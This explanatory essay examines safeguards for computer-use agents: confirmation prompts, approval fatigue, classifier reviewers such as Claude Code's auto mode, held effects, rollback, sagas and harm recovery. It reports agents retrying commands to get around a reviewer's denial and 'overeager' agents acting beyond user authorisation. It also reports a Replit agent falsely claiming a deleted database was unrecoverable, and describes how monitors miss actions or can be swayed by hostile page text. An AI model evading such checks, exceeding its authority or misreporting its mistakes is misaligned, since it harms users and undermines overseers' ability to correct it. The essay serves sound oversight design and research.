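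Letting the model decide when to ask for confirmation has a clear advantage on a website, because the model has just read the page and can usually identify which button spends money. But a single misreading can both cause a mistake and prevent the confirmation prompt. For example, a model that mistakes "Send" for "Save draft" may send a message without asking first.

A user's instructions can also discourage the model from asking for confirmation. Before OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, testers tried scenarios in which they told a dot to work entirely on its own and never ask permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that early testing showed the way dots sought confirmation could be improved, and that changes to the policy mitigated the problems in the scenarios tested.

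AWS recommends that fixed rules in ordinary program logic make the final decision about a request's risk, because hostile text on a web page could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Under its baseline, an agent can read without approval, a reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and outside messages get a stricter check.

Rules work best when the agent calls named tools, because a name like "delete volume" makes it obvious what the action does. A computer-use agent may request only a click at certain coordinates, and the same click might open a menu on one page and buy a ticket on the next. A developer can write rules about page addresses or button labels, but somebody has to update them whenever another company redesigns its website. Even a named command can be misleading. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command beginning with SELECT,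 the usual word for reading data, may still change something, depending on the functions it calls.

A second model can interpret an ambiguous action without relying on the agent's judgement. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an Auto-review feature that uses a separate model to check certain commands that would run outside a restricted area. If the model classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Anthropic also uses separate models, called safety classifiers, to guard its agent for the Chrome browser, though its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that risks remain.

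An agent may still try to get around the second model's refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. A refusal should therefore also block obvious variations on the refused action, because a person who refuses a ticket for Wednesday doesn't want the agent to buy the same ticket through another website.

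These methods are easy to combine, as Magentic-UI does with its fixed labels and its second model for ambiguous clicks.

### Approval when nobody is present

OpenAI's current browser agent doesn't need a person at the screen. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser, now that the product that absorbed Operator is no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so a task can continue after the user has closed their laptop or switched off their phone. ChatGPT pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI designed it to ask in the chat before actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment.

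Access to a website is a separate permission. The user can approve each new site, let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if the site seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. None of these settings removes the confirmation before an important action, so letting the agent open the railway's website doesn't authorize it to buy a ticket.

In ChatGPT's desktop app, the agent asks before sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending messages, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. This list covers all three commit points in the train errand. Before sharing sensitive information, ChatGPT also explains what it will share, where it will send it and why. If a form stores each field as the agent types, ChatGPT has to explain this before it starts typing.

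In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the person who approves an action doesn't need to have the agent's window open. In a preview version, a computer-using agent that needs confirmation emails a designated reviewer. The email names the agent and the tool, links to the run, gives a deadline, and has a text box for answering Yes or No. The agent pauses until the reviewer answers, and the task stops if nobody answers by the deadline. AWS likewise recommends blocking the action, or passing the request to someone else, when a reviewer doesn't respond.

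The reviewer is often not the person who requested the work. By default, Microsoft sends review requests to the person who built the computer-use tool. If an employee asks such an agent to book a train, the builder may receive the email and not know which day the employee meant.

Microsoft also warns customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. A model decides when to send them, so it may send an unnecessary request, or send none and let the agent continue when a person would have wanted it to pause.

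### Actions the agent does not recognise

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it tested how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, this rate, called recall, averaged 92%. Recall doesn't measure how often the agent asked unnecessarily, and an average can hide a category in which the agent did much worse.

OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90% looks optimistic. If 92% of the mistakes triggered a prompt, people would have had to refuse about 98% of those prompts to reach a 90% reduction (0.90 / 0.92). If they had refused only 54%, the average for the five hardest sites in Tang and colleagues' study, the reduction would have been about 50%. This comparison is rough because the 92% and the 90% measure different things, and OpenAI may have given severe mistakes more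 weight.

Newer models score higher. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 scores of 1.00 for confirming financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for confirmation in general. OpenAI doesn't call these scores recall, so the 0.94 may not be comparable to the earlier 92%. The earlier models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also scored 0.94 for confirmation in general, so progress on the less obvious cases seems to have stalled.

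OpenAI published a different and probably more useful measurement for GPT-6 Astra. It counted bad outcomes in simulated workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous requests and similar-looking files, but each could be completed safely.

| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
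|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Sol, the policy prevented about four-fifths of the unauthorized transactions but only about a third of the unauthorized communications. This is probably because a payment page is easy to recognise, while judging whether a message goes too far requires some knowledge of what the user wanted. The policy made much less difference for Astra, because the model made far fewer mistakes without it. The small rise in misdirected data is probably noise.

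OpenAI built the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary errands. They also don't show how often either model asked for confirmation. But they suggest that the benefit of a prompt shrinks as agents improve, just as the benefit of watching does. The policy prevented 31 unauthorized transactions per 100 tests with Sol and 2.5 with Astra.

A confirmation policy can also fail because nobody thought to include an action. Of the five more serious mistakes in OpenAI's early test of Operator, the list in today's desktop app would clearly cover two, an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong food order. In two others, the agent removed labels from emails in bulk, which might count as deleting data. The fifth was the misdated medication reminder, and creating a reminder isn't a purchase, a deletion or a message. A model that asked for confirmation only before irreversible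 actions probably wouldn't have asked about the reminder either.

### What a 93% acceptance rate means

If the prompt does appear, the person still has to read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

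The 93% doesn't prove that this happens, because careful and careless users can both accept 93% of prompts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user should refuse. A careful user refuses all 20, plus 50 harmless actions because they would prefer a different approach. A careless user also refuses 70 prompts, but at random, and so catches only one or two of the 20.

A researcher could tell these users apart by planting wrong actions among the right ones and counting the refusals, or by measuring whether people spend long enough on a prompt to have read it. AWS gives no data for its warning about sending every action to a reviewer, but the warning is plausible, particularly for coding. By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file, and someone who has approved forty harmless commands in an afternoon has little reason to study the next one.

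Fatigue is a stronger objection to confirming every action than to confirming the few with serious consequences. The train errand has only three commit points, so a person prompted only at those is much less likely to tire.

Approving a pattern of actions in advance can reduce the number of prompts. AWS accepts this for routine work, but advises limiting each approval to a specific command, resource or range of values. If a user wants a ticket for Tuesday, "Always allow purchases from this railway" would let the agent buy one for Wednesday without asking. "Allow one ticket for Tuesday, up to 150 euros" would prevent this, provided a program compares the date in the order with the date in the approval.

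### Asking only about what cannot be undone

Sorting actions by reversibility might seem to reduce prompts too, since the agent could make restorable changes without asking. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs, containing 8,761 calls, and counted how often their gate would have paused for approval and how often a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have done so.

The gate would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895. The two would have produced the same number of prompts in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs. Sorting by reversibility therefore didn't reduce prompts in these runs.

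The gate prompts so often partly because, once an agent has read data, it treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads instead, the number of prompts fell to 1,891, only four fewer than with the simple rule. The number probably stayed high mainly because the gate requires confirmation for compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, and these agents rarely made changes that the gate could count as exactly restorable. Saving copies of private files beforehand removed just one prompt from the ordinary runs.

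Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 recorded attacks to a particular action. The gate would have paused before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 additional pauses depended on how the gate treated web visits. A cruder rule that required confirmation only for high-severity actions would have produced just 1,087 prompts in the ordinary runs, but it would have paused before the traced action in only 9 of the 29 attacks.

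A different policy could ask less often. For instance, the person might set a spending limit for compensable actions so that the agent could buy refundable tickets without asking. The replay didn't include such a limit. All the recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the prompts. A real refusal might have changed what the agent did next and how many prompts followed.

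The gate's 1,904 prompts average about 1.6 per run, which would take a person about 24 seconds to answer at 15 seconds each. Someone who delegated ten such tasks a day would see about 16 prompts, so the replay gives little reason to worry about fatigue on this kind of work, even though sorting by reversibility saved nothing.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing the person from most decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each potentially risky action before it runs. Harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one in the current project, skip this check.

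The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased toward blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second stage is meant to release harmless actions that the first one stopped.

Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions that the company calls overeager, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. For example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague. Deleting the wrong one of two similarly named files on the train errand would be much the same mistake.

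| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 0.4% is the false-positive rate, so the classifier needlessly blocked about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. A block does relatively little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. The 17% is the false-negative rate, so the classifier let through about 9 of the 52 actions it should have stopped.

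Nine out of 52 gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the 52 were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The rate for those could be higher or lower.

Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how common overeager actions are. Suppose there are 10 among 10,000 ordinary ones. The first stage alone would miss 0.7 of them on average and block 850 ordinary actions. Both stages together would miss 1.7 and block 40. Adding the second stage therefore lets one more overeager action through and prevents 810 needless blocks. That is a sensible trade when most mistakes are easy to repair, but not for 20,000-euro transfers. A developer could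 instead send every transfer the first stage flags to a person.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In OpenAI's tests of Auto-review on synthetic cases for its dots, the reviewer also did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. Users have an advantage in judging whether they authorized an action, because they know what they meant.

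Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully. To do better than the classifier on the 52 actions, a person would have to refuse more than 83% of them. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for tired users, so the classifier may perform better than the people it replaces usually do, though not as well as they could at their best.

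Claude Code still stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it has no interface for asking, it ends the task.

The design would need some changes before it could check the ticket purchase. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and hides the results of the agent's actions because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. But a computer-use agent's results include its screenshots. Without them, the classifier might see only the request for a Tuesday ticket and a click at certain coordinates, and couldn't tell that the page shows Wednesday. If it could read the page, it could compare the dates, but a malicious page could then try to influence it.

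### A wrong date behind a correct price

A person can read a prompt carefully and still approve a mistake that the prompt doesn't show. Suppose the agent mistakenly chose Wednesday on the search page and then reached a payment page that shows only the amount. It asks, "Pay 120 euros to the railway?" The price and payee are right, so the person agrees. The person gets a ticket for the wrong day even though the agent asked at the right moment.

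The confirmation prompt has to include choices the agent made earlier. It should take them from the order itself, because an agent that failed to select Tuesday may still write "Tuesday" in its summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this kind of error when the agent's log listed three items but the shopping cart held two.

Two examples that OpenAI published for Operator show how easily a summary can hide a mistake. In one, Operator tells the user that it has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. In the other, it tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and is about to delete them. The second message doesn't mention how many emails there are or whether the user could recover them, and it could have been the same if Operator had selected the wrong ones. Each example includes a screenshot, which might reveal such an error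 if the user looks at it.

For the train ticket, a good prompt would contain roughly the following:

| What the prompt shows | Example | What it helps the person catch |
|---|---|---|
| The request in the person's own words | "Tuesday, arriving by 15:30" | A misunderstanding of the request |
| The journey as it stands in the order | Wednesday, arriving at 15:10 | The wrong day, time or station |
| The passenger | The name on the ticket | A ticket in someone else's name |
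| The total, the payee and the card | 120 euros, the railway, the personal card | An added charge or the wrong account |
| The terms | No refunds or exchanges | A mistake that looks easier to fix than it is |
| Choices the agent made without being told | Second class, no seat reservation | A wrong assumption |
| What happens without an answer | No purchase, and the fare may rise | A costly delay |

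The first two rows matter most and belong next to each other. With "Tuesday" directly above "Wednesday", the person doesn't have to remember what they asked for, which especially helps if they delegated the errand hours ago. A program can also compare the two dates and highlight the difference, or have the agent correct the order before asking for confirmation.

The approval should apply only to the order shown. If the date or the price changes before the agent clicks Pay, the agent should ask again.

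Before it sends the message, the agent should also show the complete text and the colleague's full name and address, because a first name alone won't distinguish two people called Anna. Before it deletes the booking file, it should show the exact file name, the travel date inside the file, and whether the file will go to the recycle bin.

It is harder to decide how much of its reasoning the agent should include. AWS advises giving reviewers the proposed action, the reasoning behind it, its sources and its possible consequences, because otherwise review becomes a formality. But six participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed sensible, and Anthropic's classifier did worse when it was given the agent's explanations and results. The confirmation request should probably show the facts of the order first and leave the agent's reasons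 behind a link. AWS also recommends highlighting the key decision factors, which for a train ticket are few enough to fit on a phone screen.

If this longer prompt takes 30 seconds to read instead of 15, reading it costs 25 cents. The benefit would still be 1.10 euros on the earlier assumptions, but if the side-by-side dates raised the person's chance of noticing the error from 50% to 90%, it would be about 1.99 euros.

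Some errors would remain even with a confirmation prompt. If the agent overlooked a cheaper train that also arrives by 15:30, every line of the prompt could be correct and the person would still pay too much. Listing the trains the agent compared would help only if the person knew that one was missing.

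## Delay, rollback and compensation

A confirmation prompt still requires the person to be available when the agent asks. The alternative is to let the agent finish, then have the person judge the outcome instead of overseeing each step, and undo any mistakes where the system allows it. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for software that carries out a language model's actions, calls this "post-facto validation".

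Where this works, the argument's fourth premise is false, because a person reviewing the finished result can still stop a queued message or restore a deleted file. How much a final review can achieve therefore depends on the arrangements that the developer, the railway and the mail program had in place before the agent started.

### Holding an effect until the review

Suppose the agent clicks Send at 14:00 and the mail program holds the message for 10 minutes. If the person comes back at 14:06 and sees the wrong Anna in the address line, they can still cancel the message. By 14:15 it has been sent, and all they can do is apologise.

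The review itself also takes time. Cancelling works only if

R + v < D

where D is the length of the hold, R is the time from the click to the start of the review, and v is the time the person needs to spot the error and cancel. If v is 2 minutes, a 10-minute hold gives the person 8 minutes to come back. Someone who is equally likely to return at any point in the half hour after the click would be in time in about 27% of cases (8/30). A hold of just over 32 minutes would cover all of them, but a colleague who needs the arrival time within the half hour would get it too late.

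With a computer-use agent, R also includes the rest of the run. If the agent sends the message at minute 4 of a 20-minute run, a person who waits for the finished result can't start reviewing until 16 minutes later, after the 10-minute hold has run out. To avoid this, the agent could send the message last, or the mail program could start the timer only when the agent reports that it has finished.

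A draft has no timer, so the message stays in the drafts folder until the person reviews and sends it. A confirmation prompt also waits for the person, but with a draft the agent can continue the rest of the errand in the meantime. If the person forgets to review the draft, the message is never sent. A timed hold is better when a late message would do more harm than a slightly wrong one, and a draft is better when the slightly wrong message would do more harm.

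| Step of the errand | Where the effect can wait | What happens if nobody reviews it | What ends the chance to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the colleague | Drafts folder | The colleague never gets it | Nothing |
| Message to the colleague | Send queue | The colleague gets it | The timer |
| Old booking file | Recycle bin | The file stays there for now | Someone empties the bin, or the system does |
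| Train ticket | An unpaid reservation, if the railway offers one | The seat lapses | The reservation expires |
| Train ticket | An order the customer can cancel until midnight | The ticket stands | Midnight |

The person needs to know about these deadlines. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a natural-language command line, proposes that online services return an "undo context" with every reply, including any time limit on undoing the action. A service that relies on others would combine their limits, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline. If an errand involves a message held for 10 minutes before sending, a ticket that can be cancelled until midnight and deleted files kept in a bin for a month, the whole errand can be undone for only 10 minutes. If the agent listed all three deadlines in its final report, the person would at least know to check the message first.

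The proposal is speculative, and it would need every service involved to cooperate. *NaSh* also predicts that some services would let a customer undo an action but not the payment for it, and that others would offer no undo.

A delay is easier to arrange inside one company. IT Brew describes an agent that updates a cleaning company's records from job-completion forms and might overwrite a good record. A consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary folder and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake if there are signs of overwriting.

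*Cordon* (2026) puts a similar waiting area into the agent's own software. It stages the effects of the agent's tool calls so that it can still abort them as a group. On 45 risky workflows, an agent without *Cordon* took 25.55 seconds on average, and using *Cordon* with every request approved added 5.80 seconds. Rejecting the risky transactions shortened the average to 23.64 seconds because the agent skipped the later steps. The software therefore adds little delay compared with waiting for a reviewer who is away.

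### Copies and inverse steps

Software can roll back an agent's changes by restoring a snapshot, a copy of the earlier state, or by reversing each recorded step. Suppose an agent tidies a folder of travel documents by creating a subfolder called "Old", moving three files into it and then rewriting a packing list. Restoring a snapshot puts the whole folder back as it was. To reverse the steps instead, the software restores the packing list, moves the three files back and then removes the subfolder. It has to work backwards because removing the subfolder first could delete the three files.

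A snapshot is easier to get right because nobody has to know what the agent did, so it also covers changes the agent made by accident. Inverse steps depend on a complete record. If "Old" already held a file with the same name as one of the three, the move may have replaced it, and moving the new file back doesn't restore the replaced one. But inverse steps touch only what the agent changed, whereas restoring a snapshot also discards whatever anyone else has done to the folder since it was taken.

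It helps if something other than the agent makes the backup, because then the agent can't forget to make it. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend their own tools, the surrounding software saves a file's old contents before any file tool writes to it. At the end of each turn, it bundles the saved contents into one entry so that it can undo the turn's file changes together. *L3M* treats writing a file as reversible, but not sending code to a shared server or fetching a web page. For those, it limits which servers and sites the agent can reach.

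Commercial products have the same limit. Rubrik, a data-security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. A company can't take snapshots of other organizations' systems, and a Rubrik manager told IT Brew that bank transfers, and anything else outside a company's control, are harder to undo.

### Compensation in reverse order

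The remaining option for effects in other people's systems is to offset them. The usual method, the saga, comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987 as a long piece of work divided into steps that each take effect separately. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) represents it as a sequence of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each paired with a compensating step C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step 4 fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

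A trip may need a flight, a hotel and a train. If the train is full, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, so the traveller is not left with only part of the trip booked.

The train errand also has three steps, but its compensations are much weaker:

| Step | Compensation | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | Cancel it and claim the money back | The ticket is non-refundable |
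| Message the colleague | Send a correction | The colleague has already acted on the first message, or a stranger has read it |
| Delete the old booking file | Retrieve it from the recycle bin | The agent's script bypassed the bin |

Even perfect compensations would often not be triggered. A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but the railway's system records the sale of a ticket for Wednesday as a success, even if Wednesday is the wrong day. The agent can get all three steps wrong without receiving an error message. A saga protects people from half-finished errands, but if an errand is completed wrongly, a person or a separate check has to notice the mistake and declare a failure.

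A saga can also undo too much. If the deletion fails because another program has the file open, a strict saga would send the colleague a message to ignore the last one, then try to cancel a valid ticket. The original message depends on the ticket because it reports the arrival time, but the deletion is unrelated to both.

The order of the steps also matters, and a step that has no compensation should generally come last. Suppose the traveller needs both the 120-euro ticket and a hotel room with free cancellation, and there is a 5% chance that the hotel is full. Buying the ticket first wastes 0.05 × 120 = 6 euros on average. If the agent books the room first and then finds that the train has sold out, it can cancel the room for free.

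### SagaLLM, STRATUS and POLAR

Chang and Geng apply the saga to groups of agents that plan and book travel. After the traveller approves an itinerary, the system makes the bookings. Every booking has a compensation, such as cancelling the flight and paying any fee. The system keeps a record, outside the language model, of confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation deadlines and the dependencies between bookings. It can use the dependencies to work out which bookings a failure affects, so it wouldn't have to cancel a ticket because of an unrelated deletion. If a booking fails, the system compensates, revises the affected part of the plan and shows the new plan to the traveller.

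Keeping the record outside the model is sensible, because models lose track of constraints when plans change, and one of those constraints could be a hotel's cancellation deadline. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a family had to have Thanksgiving dinner on the table at 6:00 p.m., with somebody at home while the turkey was in the oven. When the father's flight was delayed by three hours, Claude 3.7 produced a schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30.

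But the test problems were about planning and replanning, so they provide little evidence about compensation. Cancelling also has its own commit point. If the agent cancels a flight because the train is full, and the same flight then costs 200 euros more, the compensation has caused a loss that nobody can reverse.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of a trigger for rollback in a setting where that is possible, the repair of cloud services. It presents a team of agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures. As Kang and colleagues describe it, each attempted repair is a transaction with a saved starting point, and an Undo Agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so far. A single number measures the failure's severity. If an attempted repair makes the failure worse, the Undo Agent reverses the actions taken, and the system can try something else from a known state.

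*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, reports that STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. It rates this evidence two levels below reports from systems in production. The approach requires a way to measure failure. Software can detect that a cloud service has got worse, but a railway's website works just as well after an agent buys a ticket for the wrong day.

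Before an agent's proposed call runs, POLAR works backwards through its list of inverses to assemble a recovery sequence. In the main tests, it blocked any call that scored below 0.80, so a call with a cancellation fee could pass if the fee's loss weight was 0.1 but not if it was 0.25.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average score of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points and lowered the scores of the two strongest. It helped in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. A simplified version of SagaLLM's approach, based on registered compensations, also helped the four weaker models on the airline tasks, but less than POLAR did. The score measures task completion, so these results don't show how many permanent mistakes either method prevented.

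### When the agent can't tell whether it has paid

All three systems depend on somebody knowing which actions took effect. Suppose the railway accepts the payment, but the connection drops before the confirmation page loads. The agent sees an error, and if it clicks Pay again, the traveller may own two non-refundable tickets.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks such as wire transfers and subscription renewals. It ran every task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the acknowledgement lost after the action had gone through. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents succeeded in 84% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the matching run with a lost acknowledgement succeeded only 47% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53% of the runs with a lost acknowledgement.

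One remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. With keys, success on the wire transfer rose from 65% to 100%. But only three of the 12 tasks in the main test used services that supported keys. On five others, where nothing blocked a repeated request, the agents produced duplicates in all 400 runs even with keys attached. A local log of past actions hardly helped, because it showed what the agent had requested and not what the service had done.

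The models in the main test were small (3 and 8 billion parameters), so we can infer little from the exact rates about a current computer-use agent. But Sah and colleagues found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault in larger commercial models. As a simple precaution, an agent using a browser can open the list of orders before clicking Pay a second time.

Restoring the agent can cause the same problem. If an operator returns it to a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent no longer remembers paying, but the railway still has the money. The agent then generates the request again, and the railway treats it as a new order.

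### Restoring a file that somebody else has edited

For a final review to be enough, five things have to go right:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Someone finds the error in time | The traveller notices the wrong date after the cancellation deadline |
| Someone or something saved the earlier state | The agent overwrote a file that had no earlier versions |
| The saved copy survives | The backup was on the disk that the agent erased |
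| Undoing the mistake preserves later work | The old copy replaces a colleague's new paragraph |
| No outsider has acted on the effect | The colleague has already left for the station |

The person also needs the authority to write the earlier state back, which was one of the conditions for exact restoration. Even without that requirement, if each of the other five were met independently in 90% of cases, all five would be met in only 59%.

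Preserving later work is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because a restored file looks correct. Waghmare and Sufi tested it with four small text files. An agent edited each file, and in some cases another person edited it afterward. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the whole earlier file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes.

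| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited a different paragraph | Later edit lost | No change made, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | No change made, later edit kept | No change made, later edit kept |

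All four files gave the same result in every cell. Restoring the whole file destroyed the later edit each time, while the merge undid the agent's work cleanly as long as the two edits didn't overlap. When they did, the merge left the file unchanged, and a person would have to resolve the overlap. Four files show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in an office. The later edits came one at a time, so the experiment doesn't cover two people saving at the same moment.

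Waghmare and Sufi found similar exceptions in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files. Undoing an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes) worked. If the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the same undo restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was in progress. If another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, going back one step removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place.

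In one database test, the agent created a table and the undo step deleted it. If someone had added a row in between, that row was lost too. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only "before" and "after" would have reported a perfect recovery. In another test, the agent's update had already taken effect by the time the tool returned, so the database's rollback command had nothing to undo.

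This makes an early review more valuable even when the error is fully reversible. If the person restores the file a minute after the agent's edit, they probably won't lose any later work. After a week, the file may have dozens of later edits, and the person has to either lose them or repair the mistake by hand.

### Replit's mistaken agent

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could restore his deleted database. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated the answer, and that the company had since made sure the agent searched its documentation to give users more accurate information.

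Replit's checkpoints worked in this case, but the agent wrongly said that the data could not be restored. A person who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand or, worse, saved new work that a later restoration would have overwritten. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is an unreliable source on whether the mistake is permanent, so the person should check with the service that stores the data.

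People can also make the opposite mistake of counting on a copy that no longer exists, which is harder to recover from. The cleanup that allegedly deleted 48,218 files also deleted their stored history, and PocketOS had to rely on backups that Railway kept at another site. A backup gives little protection against an agent that can delete it along with the data, so it is safer to keep the backup where the agent's credentials don't work and to test restoring from it before anyone needs to.

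### Asking an agent to repair the damage

An agent may be able to do some of the recovery itself. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies what people want from an agent that has already caused harm. In one scenario, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It then deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access to the spreadsheet, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned what happened.

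The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the explanations they drew up eight criteria, including how likely a plan is to work, how fast it is, whether it causes new harm and whether it respects the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 pairwise comparisons of plans. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough.

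Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues see this as genuine disagreement about priorities. An agent therefore has good reason to ask before it starts a large repair, since one user may want a wrong message deleted quietly while another wants everyone who received it to know.

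Li and colleagues used the comparisons to train a small model that ranks recovery plans. For their benchmark, BackBench, they prepared 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop in which the agent starts from a harmful situation and has either 15 or 50 steps to deal with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked either alone or with help choosing among ten candidate plans. Human judges compared the complete recoveries:

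| How the agent chose its plan | Rating points above Claude alone | Estimated chance that a judge prefers it to Claude alone |
|---|---|---|
| A language model applied the eight criteria | 75 | 61% |
| The trained model ranked the plans | 120 | 67% |

Generating several plans and choosing carefully among them produced better recoveries, and the advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps. But the judges chose the better of two attempts, which may still have left some of the harm in place. In the chat example, deleting the message can't change what colleagues read while it was up. Li and colleagues say that some damage is irreversible and that recovery should complement prevention.

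Undoing external effects like this has received the least research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that carry memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27, about 6%, offered any kind of rollback. That count includes reverting a stored fact and compensating for a half-finished task, which are both easier than undoing a payment. Ding and colleagues judge that undoing external effects is rarer still, and they found that none of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

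The review concentrates on persistent memory, so it may omit work on undo from other fields. *UndoBench*, which appeared a few months later, measures recovery success, but on simulated services. It would be more useful to know how often a real railway or hotel accepts an agent's cancellation and how much it charges.

The harm-recovery study also leaves out detecting the harm, which is the most difficult step for a final review. Li and colleagues assume that something has already detected it, so the agent starts out knowing that the situation is bad. The traveller with a ticket for the wrong day has to notice the mistake without that help.

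A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the railway accepts 90% of cancellation requests, and making one takes five minutes, worth 2.50 euros. Suppose also that the traveller reviews the order before the deadline and notices the wrong date in 13 cases out of 24, the rate at which people caught wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. The mistake costs an average of 2.50 + 0.1 × 120 = 14.50 euros if they notice it and 120 euros if they don't, so a wrong ticket costs about 63 euros on average.

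That would fall to about 56 euros if the railway accepted every cancellation. It would fall to about 25 euros if the railway still accepted only 90% but the traveller noticed the wrong date 90% of the time. For this ticket, noticing the mistake more often would save almost six times as much as guaranteed cancellation.

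## What is left for a live watcher

A person who delegates the train errand can watch all ten minutes of it, answer a prompt at each commit point, have the effects held until they come back, or repair the damage afterwards. These safeguards fail in different places:

| Step | Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
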